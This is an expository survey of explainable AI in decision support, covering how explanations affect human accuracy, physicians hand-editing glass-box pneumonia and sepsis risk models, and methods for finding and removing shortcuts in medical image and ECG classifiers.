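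Pesapane has since given a similar warning in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that a heatmap shows where the AI reacted but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Pesapane advises radiologists to treat the heatmap as a reason to look again and to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. The Milan study offers little support for forming an opinion first. When the radiologists had judged the mammogram first, they still changed a correct answer to match the altered advice in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps, almost the same as the 36.1% when the advice came first.

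### The average effect across studies

Other experiments have mostly found much smaller benefits than the one at Siemens. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people had to choose between categories, such as whether a review was genuine or fake. To compare different tasks, Haag used the standardised mean difference:

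d = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of people's scores

On average, people who had an AI's advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary. They scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who had the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the advice. If the standard deviation were ten percentage points, explanations would add less than one point.

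On the same scale, the effects that Senoner and colleagues found are about 1.0 for the factory workers, 0.5 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the online participants. They argue that earlier studies gave a poor picture of real work because they mostly used lay people or simplified tasks. But their online participants were amateurs and still gained far more than the average in Haag's analysis, which weakens the argument about lay people. The circuit-board task seems to have suited heatmaps unusually well.

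Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Researchers often had not explained how they assigned people to groups, or had left out more than a tenth of the participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits from explanations over AI advice alone. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

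The Siemens experiment excluded 14% of its workers, which would count against it under these criteria, but the researchers had set the exclusion rules in advance, and the result held when they included everyone. Pesapane's mammography study would not have qualified for Haag's meta-analysis, which excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what they learn in one round can affect the next.

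Explanations had a small effect on average, but the effect varied. Chance explains only about half of the variation between the results, and five unusual comparisons account for most of the rest. The type of explanation did not account for the variation. Feature attributions, including heatmaps, had an effect of 0.11, similar past examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more. A heatmap fits the search for a loose component because it points to a place the worker can inspect.

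Evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that AI assistance had a positive result in 76 of the 87 studies that compared people working with and without it. But it found that adding explanations or estimates of the AI's uncertainty helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### Explanations that make wrong advice persuasive

Explanations can help and harm in the same experiment, depending on whether the advice is right. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 real cases each. The students estimated how likely each diagnosis was, received advice from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, then estimated again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Some students got only the advice, while others also got written reasons for it, such as the symptoms that pointed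 to the diagnosis.

Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. In both cases, the students had become more willing to follow the AI. Their estimates shifted as if the AI's accuracy were 88.2% when it was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, both higher than the true figure. Wrong advice that came with an explanation did the most harm to students who were unsure of the diagnosis to begin with, who were also the ones who most needed help.

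Khanna and colleagues put the net benefit at 3.2 points, but their other figures give a smaller one:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 = 3.2 − 1.2 = about 1.9 points

The 3.2 points are the gain from correct advice alone. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 52% of the time. Almost any useful AI is right more often than that, so a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that explanations were working and miss that its doctors had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

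The radiologists' results fit the same pattern. With heatmaps, they agreed with the AI 9.7 points more often when it was right and 6.9 points more often when it was wrong. The factory workers agreed with it 5.1 points more often when it was right and 10.5 points less often when it was wrong, so only the workers used the heatmaps to tell good advice from bad. A written argument for a diagnosis may be even harder to check than a heatmap, because its conclusion can be wrong even when all the symptoms it lists are real.

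Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a set level. They estimate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them. Doctors would not see persuasive explanations when the AI's confidence is low, but they would still see explanations for its confident mistakes.

Pesapane recommends that radiologists write one line each time they and the AI disagree, so that after a year their department knows where the AI tends to fail. This would give the AI's developers specific cases to investigate. But a record of disagreements leaves out every case in which the radiologist accepted wrong advice. To find those, the department would have to check the readings on which both agreed against later biopsies and scans.

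## Physicians editing hospital risk models by hand

Doctors can correct a glass-box risk model by redrawing any part of its curves that might endanger patients, rather than overruling its predictions one at a time. The best-known argument for doing so is based on a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the case to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. One program learned readable rules from past records, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers assumed that their most accurate models, which were neural networks, had learned the same thing. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the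 networks had learned. For example, if doctors had treated pregnant women aggressively, as they had asthma patients, the networks might have rated these women as safe to send home.

The researchers chose logistic regression, which has one visible weight per input, even though it was less accurate than the networks. On one dataset, its AUC was 0.77 and theirs was 0.86. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

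### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The asthma rule described a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The models had no input for treatment, so its benefit appeared as a lower risk for patients with asthma.

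Such a model can be accurate and still dangerous. Suppose the risk of death is 10% for patients without asthma, and for patients with asthma it is 6% in intensive care and 20% at home. If all the asthma patients in the records went to intensive care, the model will predict a 6% risk for them. That prediction is correct as long as hospitals keep treating them this way. But if a hospital sends a patient with asthma home because of the prediction, the patient's risk rises to 20%. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs to know each patient's risk without admission, but the model estimates the risk under usual care.

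In a 2022 talk, Caruana said the original model was a good one for health insurers, who need to know what will happen under usual care. It needed repair only for use in treatment decisions.

Caruana and colleagues trained a glass-box model on 14,199 patients from the 1990s project and found the asthma pattern again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, probably because those patients had received early and aggressive care too. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern. The glass-box model was at least as accurate as the alternatives they tried, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

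### Why deleting the asthma input may not help

Deleting the asthma input and retraining the model might not fully remove the false pattern, because the records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which the retrained model could use to recover part of it. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining changes the curves of any inputs correlated with it. Asthma's false protective effect might then spread over several curves, where a doctor would find it harder to recognise.

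Editing the model after training avoids this. The asthma term absorbs much of the treatment effect during training, and a doctor can then set that term to zero without changing the other curves. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues made this edit with GAM Changer, a tool they built for redrawing the curves of glass-box models.

After the edit, asthma doesn't affect a patient's predicted risk. The prediction is probably still too low, since Caruana and colleagues write that asthma patients have a much higher risk outside hospital. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative and say that only further experiments can show whether the score should be higher. The edit also doesn't change the terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain, so an asthma patient with either condition still gets a lower score than they should.

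### Redrawing a temperature curve

Wang and colleagues also edited a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician on the team had trained it on records of 26,564 children from a large hospital. It belonged to the same family as Amsterdam's Smart Check. It used seven measurements, such as temperature and heart rate, and 83 keywords from the stated reason for the visit to predict whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis. The physician made the edits on a video call after discussing each one with three other researchers.

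Temperature had the most influence on the predictions. Its curve was U-shaped, which made sense because both fever and an abnormally low temperature can be signs of sepsis. Three details did not make sense to the physician.

The curve had a peak near 96°F, so a child at 96°F got a higher score than a colder child at 95°F. The physician knew of no physiological reason for this and replaced the curve between 95 and 96.5°F with a straight line:

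f′(x) = f(95) + [(x − 95) / 1.5] × [f(96.5) − f(95)]

Here f is the old curve, f′ is the new one and x is the temperature. The scores at the two ends stay the same, and the scores around 96°F fall.

Between 100 and 104°F, the curve was mostly flat, which the physician thought plausible because of fever-reducing drugs. But it dipped between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected another treatment effect. Doctors may wait to see how a child responds to a fever drug, so treatment for sepsis may start too late for the model to count it. The dip could make these children look healthier than they were. To remove it, the physician gave the whole stretch one constant score, copied from one end of the selection:

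f′(x) = c

Several smaller dips appeared between 104 and 105.5°F, although the risk should not fall as a fever gets worse. Here the physician used isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve to the original that never goes down. The model's curve consists of short flat steps, so the calculation is:

minimise Σ n(i) × [f′(i) − f(i)]², with f′(1) ≤ f′(2) ≤ f′(3) and so on

In this formula, n(i) is the number of patients on step i. Suppose one step has 30 children and a score of 1.0, and the next has 10 children and a score of 0.8. Both steps get the weighted average, (30 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.8) / 40 = 0.95. The dip disappears, but the 30 children on the first step now score slightly lower.

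The physician considered this edit safe because a child whose temperature fell in a dip might otherwise miss treatment and die. That argument holds for the dips but not for the peak at 96°F, where the edit made the model less likely to raise an alarm.

Choosing the editing operation also took medical judgement. The curve for breathing rate fluctuated between 7 and 40 breaths a minute above normal. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau between 8 and 28. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at these rates and seldom need treatment for sepsis, so the physician used isotonic regression, which kept the plateau. For very low blood pressure, the physician raised the scores even though many such readings are measurement errors, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that they might make the opposite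 choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are the greater danger.

### The effect on accuracy and the safeguards

Before editing, the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.865 on test data. Wang and colleagues give no figure for the edited version.

They do report how one edit to the pneumonia model affected its accuracy. The model's predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, and they raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients they had loaded into the tool, and two of those became false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. Caruana and colleagues had already judged that the drop in risk was probably not real, since the data included very few people that old.

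An edit that affects 28 people can hardly change the overall accuracy, even if it is wrong for all of them. GAM Changer therefore also shows accuracy for the patients in the edited range, or for a chosen subgroup such as women. It also compares the affected patients with everyone else. In this case, the comparison showed that they were disproportionately women, who tend to live longer. The tool saves each edit with the time and a note of the reason, and users can go back to any earlier version. They must confirm every edit before saving the model.

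Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards cannot rule out biased or malicious edits. They also loaded random samples of the training data for both sessions, so the figures on the screen showed how well the edited models fitted data used to train the originals.

### Whether experts should overrule the data

Doctors know things that aren't in the records, such as why patients with asthma survived. Better data may also be impossible to collect, because it would usually be unethical to withhold intensive care from some of these patients to find out how many would die. Because the curves add up, an editor can see everything an edit changes, which was not true of the activation edits to hiring models.

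But a strange bump may reflect a real effect. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that people who live past 100 may have genes that help them survive pneumonia.

In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) measured the possible drawbacks of such edits. Their model predicted where the ground had slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. It rated sites with very shallow groundwater as safer, although wet ground should be more likely to slide. The training data had 21 sites with groundwater within 0.7 metres of the surface, and only two of those had slid. The researchers redrew the curves for groundwater, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest river, and replaced parts of the terms that combined them.

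After the edits, accuracy on test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but introduced 109 errors, 78 of them false alarms. One site 90 metres from a river shook hard but did not slide. The original model predicted this correctly because it treated that combination of distance and shaking as a sign of safety, which contradicts the physics. The edited model, which was consistent with the physics, wrongly predicted a slide.

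Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor missing from the model, such as soil type, had protected these sites. They prefer the edited model because it agrees with expert knowledge. However, no treatment had distorted these outcomes, so the edited model really was less accurate for Christchurch. It might do better in a city with different soil, but the test sites all came from the same earthquake.

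### Editing for regulators and customers

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. On a seven-point scale, they gave the tool an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment. The researchers recruited them from an online forum for a software library that builds such models, so the participants were likely to be sympathetic to the tool. The study did not test whether their edits improved the model.

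All seven participants had seen models learn patterns that made no sense, and most already corrected them by removing inputs or adjusting the training. Two of those in finance had to do so because American lenders must explain a refusal to the applicant, and an odd curve in the model makes for an odd explanation. At one firm, a legal compliance team decided which inputs to keep. Another participant had built software to smooth the curves automatically and reported that removing small bumps had made models more accurate in use.

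The participants disagreed about one curve, where the model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, because people who have never borrowed may repay less reliably. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third left it alone, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first. Raising the score in this case meant deciding how to treat applicants rather than correcting an error. One participant worried that the tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they liked, and another thought retraining the model until it learned the expected pattern would be more objective.

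### Test data with the same fault

The usual way to settle such a disagreement, checking the edited model on new data, does not work for asthma. In the invented example, only 6% of the asthma patients in the test data would have died, because they too went to intensive care. A model that predicted 6% would therefore look perfect, while one that predicted 20%, the correct risk for a patient sent home, would look badly wrong. This means a good edit can reduce measured accuracy as much as a bad one. Data from another hospital would help with a shortcut such as the tint of tissue images, but it would not help with asthma if that hospital also sends asthma patients to intensive care.

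Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that this problem is widespread because medical records describe doctors' reactions as well as patients' illnesses. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without test results, vital signs or notes, these models nearly matched the published results of models that used the full record.

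They also cite an early sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital records software. Its AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. In a similar test, the AUC of an updated version fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues caution that leaving out predictions also changes which patients are included, so the size of a drop does not measure how much a model relied on doctors' judgement.

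The label in the sepsis model that Wang and colleagues edited records whether a child was treated, not whether the child had sepsis. If doctors missed sepsis in some children, both the training and the test data would count those children as healthy, and redrawing the model's temperature curve could not correct that error.

Results from live use don't always reveal a model's faults. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because a model rated them low-risk, the extra deaths would expose the fault, though too late for those patients. But if the hospital withheld treatment from patients whom a model expected to die, their deaths would make the model look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies.

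*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a way to measure how a model affects patients. When a hospital treats everyone above a certain risk score, patients just above and just below that score should be very similar, so a difference in their outcomes can show the effect of assigning treatment. The method is harder to apply if the hospital keeps updating the model, because the outcomes of earlier patients then affect the treatment of later ones.

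Other researchers try to avoid the fault during training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes counterfactual risk models, which in the pneumonia case would estimate a patient's risk if the hospital did not admit them. This requires records of similar patients who went home, and few patients with asthma did. In *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025), experts mark relevant information in the records so that training can adjust for the reasons behind past treatment. Like hand-editing, this method depends on what the experts know, but it applies their knowledge before the model learns the wrong pattern.

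### What became of the sepsis model

Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital and to study its performance over time. They do not appear to have published on either since, and it is unclear whether the hospital ever used the model. The tool's public code did not change between October 2023 and April 2025, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms. Scientists have used the same kind of editing in other fields. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes its use on a model that finds severe storm clouds in satellite images.

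*In Vivo Performance of a Machine Learning Model Predicting Pediatric Sepsis* (2023) reports a live study of a different model for sepsis in children, which nobody had edited in this way. The study followed 43,337 children over seven months in an emergency department. The model caught 17 of the 41 cases of severe sepsis and raised roughly 350 false alarms. The researchers compared its alerts with the children's final diagnoses rather than with the treatment they received. A similar study of the edited model could have shown whether removing the dips helped it catch more sick children, and whether removing the peak at 96°F caused it to miss any.

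## Finding and removing shortcuts in medical image and heart-signal classifiers

A doctor can redraw the temperature curve of a sepsis model because temperature is one of its inputs. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, so if it has learned to rely on sticking plasters, it has no separate curve for plasters that a doctor could redraw. Someone first has to discover that the classifier relies on plasters, then find out how the network represents them. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tested a procedure for doing this, called Reveal2Revise, on skin images, pictures from inside the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical signals. Its four steps are to reveal the shortcut, model it as a concept direction, revise the classifier and test it again.

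### Natural and planted shortcuts

In ISIC2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, plasters appear only beside ordinary moles, while rulers and ink marks often appear beside malignant growths. A classifier trained on these images may learn to treat a plaster as a sign of no cancer, and then miss a melanoma next to one. In chest X-rays, pacemakers are more common in patients with an enlarged heart, so a classifier may rely on the pacemaker instead of the size of the heart.

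These shortcuts came from the way doctors treat and photograph patients. Pahde and colleagues also planted others, so that they could add the same mark to any test image and see whether the prediction changed.

| Data | Natural shortcuts | Planted shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin images | Plasters, rulers, ink marks, reflections | A black circle, as if seen through a microscope, in 20% of melanoma images |
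| Gut images | Insertion tubes, mostly in images without disease | A timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| Chest X-rays | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |
| ECGs | None studied | A constant signal in the first second of one lead, in 50% of recordings with a thickened heart muscle |

They found natural shortcuts in all three kinds of image, and could identify the affected images and mark where the object was. But they report the accuracy of corrected classifiers only for the planted shortcuts. All four planted marks accompany disease and so cause false alarms, whereas the plaster accompanies harmless moles and would cause missed cancers, which are more dangerous.

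### Revealing the black circle

Pahde and colleagues applied all four steps to the planted black circle. In the first, they used Spectral Relevance Analysis to group the heatmaps of a ResNet50 network. They looked only at melanoma images, because otherwise the groups might simply have matched the diagnoses.

The images with black circles formed a clear cluster because the circle is always in the same place. Images with rulers, which can lie anywhere, were scattered among the rest. When the researchers grouped the images by how much each of the network's internal features had contributed to the prediction, the images with rulers formed a cluster too. They also grouped the neurons and found a large, separate set that responded to the circle's black border.

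An expert has to inspect such groups, because an unusual one may reflect a rare but genuine sign of disease. A very common shortcut may not look unusual. For example, half of the ECGs from patients with a thickened heart muscle contained the planted signal, and these ECGs formed an ordinary cluster. Another method, which summarises the typical ways a network reaches a diagnosis, identified them. The extra brightness in the X-rays was easy to find by grouping images but harder by inspecting neurons, because the example images for each neuron did not make it obvious.

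At least one method detected each shortcut that Pahde and colleagues were looking for. Because they knew what to look for, this result is little help in estimating how often a hospital would find a shortcut that nobody suspected.

### Ranking images by a bias score

In the second step, the researchers fitted a concept direction that separated the network's activations for images with and without the circle. They could then give any image a bias score:

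s = h · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of activations that image x produces at one layer, and h is the concept direction. The score is the sum of each activation times the matching number in h. If a layer has two neurons and h is (0.6, 0.8), an image with activations (5, 5) scores 3 + 4 = 7, and one with activations (1, 2) scores 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. The first image is therefore more likely to contain the circle.

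The score saves an expert from looking through the whole collection. The expert starts with the few affected images from the first step and fits a direction to them. The computer then ranks the images still labelled as clean, and the expert checks those with the highest scores, corrects any wrong labels and fits the direction again. These steps repeat until the labels stop changing.

Images with rulers or plasters were easy to rank, and the AUC for rulers was at least 0.99 at every layer tested. Several of the highest-scoring images labelled clean contained rulers, pacemakers or faint ink that earlier annotators had missed.

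For pacemakers, the choice of layer mattered much more. The AUC was 0.70 in an early layer of the VGG16 network and 0.98 in a later one. Average precision, which is high when most images near the top of the list contain the object, is a better guide to the expert's workload. It rose from 0.16 to 0.87 between the same two layers. Directions usually ranked images better than single neurons did, but one neuron in ResNet50 reached an average precision of 0.95 for pacemakers, while the best direction in that network reached 0.83.

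The researchers could also trace the bias score back to the pixels and turn the resulting heatmap into a mask that marks the object. The masks for timestamps matched the true area fairly well. The masks for the black circle covered only its border, because the networks responded to that part. A person marking the circle by hand would probably have filled in the whole black area, including parts that had no effect on the prediction.

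### Three kinds of correction

The third step revises the network. One method, published in 2017 as Right for the Right Reasons, continues the training with a penalty on attribution inside the marked region:

L = L(class) + λ Σ [ m(i) × ∂ log f(x) / ∂x(i) ]², summed over all pixels i

L(class) is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The mask m(i) is 1 for pixels inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere. The fraction is a simple attribution that measures how fast the logarithm of the network's output f(x) changes when pixel i changes slightly. Squaring it makes the penalty apply whether the pixel raises or lowers the output. λ sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too low, the network keeps using the shortcut, and if it is too high, the network may also stop using valid signs.

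This method can't correct for brightness, which has no region to mark. A second method penalises sensitivity along the concept direction instead:

penalty = [ ∇f(a) · h ]²

The expression in brackets measures how fast the output changes as the activations move along h. To use the method, one needs to know only which images contain the artefact, not where it is.

The third method removes the direction without retraining. It uses the formula that Karvonen and Marks applied to hiring models, but sets every image's bias score to the average for clean images instead of a midpoint between two groups. A variant makes this change only when an image appears to contain the artefact.

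For corrections that use a direction, Pahde and colleagues recommend computing h from how the activations vary with the labels, rather than fitting it to separate two groups of images. A fitted direction may tilt to cancel out unrelated variation, so it can detect a ruler well without representing it accurately. With yes-or-no labels, their formula gives the difference between the two groups' average activations.

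### How well the corrections worked

For the final step, the researchers used a clean test set and a misleading one, which had the planted artefact in images of every class so that it no longer gave any information about the diagnosis. They compared VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The first two are older designs that build up a picture from local patterns, and the third is a newer design related to language models. Each cell gives the percentage correct on clean images, then on misleading ones.

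| Data and network | Uncorrected | Region penalty | Direction penalty | Direction removed | Removed only where detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin, VGG16 | 85 / 25 | 82 / 73 | 82 / 64 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 |
| Skin, ResNet50 | 87 / 28 | 84 / 51 | 86 / 76 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 |
| Skin, transformer | 81 / 27 | 77 / 59 | 81 / 31 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 30 |
| Gut, VGG16 | 97 / 67 | 97 / 96 | 96 / 95 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 |
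| Gut, ResNet50 | 97 / 62 | 97 / 82 | 97 / 96 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 |
| Gut, transformer | 93 / 42 | 92 / 54 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| X-ray, VGG16 | 83 / 53 | not possible | 83 / 82 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 |
| X-ray, ResNet50 | 81 / 44 | not possible | 82 / 79 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 |
| X-ray, transformer | 80 / 25 | not possible | 80 / 31 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 32 |

The uncorrected networks relied heavily on the planted marks. When every skin image had a black circle, ResNet50 misclassified 85% of the non-melanoma growths as melanoma, compared with 2% on clean images.

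For the two older networks, the direction penalty was the most consistent correction. It raised ResNet50's accuracy on the misleading skin images from 28% to 76% and lowered its accuracy on the clean ones by only one point. On the gut images and X-rays, it almost eliminated the accuracy gap between the two test sets. On the skin images, the region penalty worked better than the direction penalty for VGG16 but much worse for ResNet50.

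The region penalty results in the table depend on perfect masks, which the researchers had because they planted the marks themselves. With masks computed from the bias score, VGG16 did almost as well on the misleading skin images (70% to 73%). ResNet50 reached only 43% or 44%, compared with 51% with perfect masks.

Removing the direction from every image caused the worst damage. VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images fell from 85% to 42%, and the edited network did better on images with the circle than on images without it. Editing only the images that seemed to contain the circle restored clean accuracy to 84%, but accuracy on the misleading images hardly changed. Pahde and colleagues point out that a network edited without retraining cannot learn a better way to make the diagnosis.

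The corrections based on a concept direction largely failed on the transformer, gaining at most seven points on the misleading images. Even the region penalty left large gaps. Yet the direction penalty had reduced the transformer's measured sensitivity along the direction to zero on all three datasets. The shortcut must have been affecting the predictions in a way that a measurement along that one direction could not detect. A developer who checked only this measurement would have wrongly concluded that the correction had worked.

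By contrast, the ECG classifier's behaviour improved after the corrections, although its reliance on the planted signal, as measured along the concept direction, rose slightly. On misleading recordings, the uncorrected classifier wrongly reported a thickened heart muscle in 43% of patients without one. The region penalty reduced this to 32%, the direction penalty to 9% and removing the direction to 2%.

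Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem in the ECGs, because the uncorrected classifier scored 94% on the misleading recordings and 96% on clean ones. The difference was probably this small because the score averages over 23 heart conditions, so a 43% error rate on one of them lowers the average by only about two points.

All these test sets came from the same collections as the training data, so the results don't measure performance in a clinic, and none of these corrected networks has been shown to work in one. The results do show that a correction can remove a known mark that always looks much the same, which is easier than removing plasters of every size and colour.

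### Shortcuts that overlap with signs of disease

An ink mark may cross the edge of a mole, and a mole's shape helps dermatologists judge whether it is malignant. Penalising the classifier for using anything inside the mark would also discourage it from using that edge. Working with a concept direction avoids this overlap in location, but the directions for the shortcut and the disease may also overlap. For example, a network may represent the colours of a skin lesion and natural differences in skin tone in similar ways.

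The loss can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose a sign of melanoma moves the activations one unit along a direction d, and the classifier reads its answer from the position along d. The shortcut's direction, h, has a length of one and overlaps with d by 0.6, where 0 means that they are at right angles and 1 that they are identical. Removing h leaves:

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

The classifier now registers only 64% of the original signal, so it may miss some faint melanomas. With an overlap of 0.9, it would register 19%.

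Sometimes it isn't clear whether a feature is a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues found that ResNet50 used a bluish tint, among other unusual features, to predict melanoma, and they treat the tint as an artefact. The tint can come from the camera or the lighting, but a blue-white haze over a mole is also a recognised sign of melanoma, so a dermatologist would need to look at the images before anyone removed the feature. A pacemaker raises a similar question. It is real evidence of a heart problem, but it does not show whether the heart is enlarged, and a classifier that relies on it may miss an enlarged heart in a patient without a pacemaker.

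Pahde and colleagues suggest computing the bias score from each feature's contribution to a particular diagnosis instead of from the activations. An expert could then treat a feature as an artefact for one diagnosis and as valid evidence for another.

### Searching a dataset before training

Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool for this developed by Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's journal publication in July 2026.

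G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute of the data, such as a patient's age or the year of an image. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the attribute A. Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the image alone. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because a classifier can't use an attribute that it can't detect in the image.

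If older patients have more melanomas, a model trained to detect age from images could rely on the melanoma itself. When the disease affects how the image looks, the tool therefore trains separate age detectors for malignant and benign images.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC2019, the collection with the plasters and rulers.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
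| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Height and width came near the top even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. The original size probably indicates the type of camera or the clinic, which leave other traces in the picture. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, describes a classifier trained partly on images from a cancer clinic that has its own camera and often uses rulers. The classifier may associate both with cancer, but someone who later photographs a mole with a phone will use neither.

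For a yes-or-no attribute and two equally common diagnoses, a utility of 0.05 means that the attribute matches the diagnosis about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To test how much harm this could do, Drenkow and colleagues planted an easily visible artefact with the same utility, trained a classifier, and reversed the relationship between artefact and diagnosis in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real attributes are harder to see and seldom reverse completely.

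The tool also works on text and tables. In medical notes that the researchers had labelled for stigmatising language, medical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

An expert still has to judge the results, because a true sign of disease also scores high on both measures. Skin colour's utility of zero means only that skin colour does not help predict the diagnosis in this collection. A classifier could still work better on some skin colours than on others. G-AUDIT also can't find a shortcut that nobody has recorded, so it would miss the plasters unless someone first labelled them. The bias score from Reveal2Revise could help with the labelling.

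The tool's 2023 predecessor, *Data AUDIT*, passed a test with planted artefacts and hundreds of trained models, finding marks that were nearly invisible. Neither version corrects the problems it finds, so developers still have to collect more balanced data or use one of the corrections above.

### Audits of classifiers on the market

Surgical ink marks have misled a skin-cancer classifier that was already on sale. In *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Fink and Toberer (2019) tested the classifier, which was approved for medical use in Europe, on 130 moles and other pigmented growths, 23 of them melanomas. Blue surgical ink raised its melanoma scores and led to more false positives, and heatmaps linked these to the ink. The Jerusalem Post reports a 40% increase in false positives from such marks.

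The likely cause was that ink had appeared more often beside melanomas in the training images. Winkler and colleagues advised doctors to keep ink out of images meant for the classifier, rather than changing the classifier itself. This change to the process works immediately and needs no access to the network, but it depends on every clinic following the advice.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues later used the same 130 growths to test how scale bars affect Moleanalyzer-pro, a product of the German company FotoFinder. Because every version of an image showed the same growth, they could attribute a change in the score to the scale bar. According to FotoFinder's *Moleanalyzer pro* page, the online version now offers a heatmap that can help doctors see whether an artefact influenced the score. A doctor who sees a bright patch over a ruler can disregard the score, which is a decision correction. This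 may be easier than the radiologists' task with chest X-rays, since a ruler is easy to tell from a tumour.

Heatmaps are less useful for finding shortcuts such as colour or texture. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) instead examined skin classifiers with counterfactual images. The team trained an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier changed its answer between benign and malignant, according to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024). Dermatologists then noted how the images in each pair differed, such as in pigmentation or texture. Their judgement matters because a change in a mole's pigment may be a good reason to suspect cancer, while a change in the surrounding skin may not be.

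The audit covered five classifiers, including two smartphone apps and an early version of ModelDerm. ModelDerm later received approval in Europe, and the audit's findings about it may not apply to the approved version. The method needs many predictions from a classifier but no documentation of how the classifier works, so outsiders can use it on a product if they can run the software.

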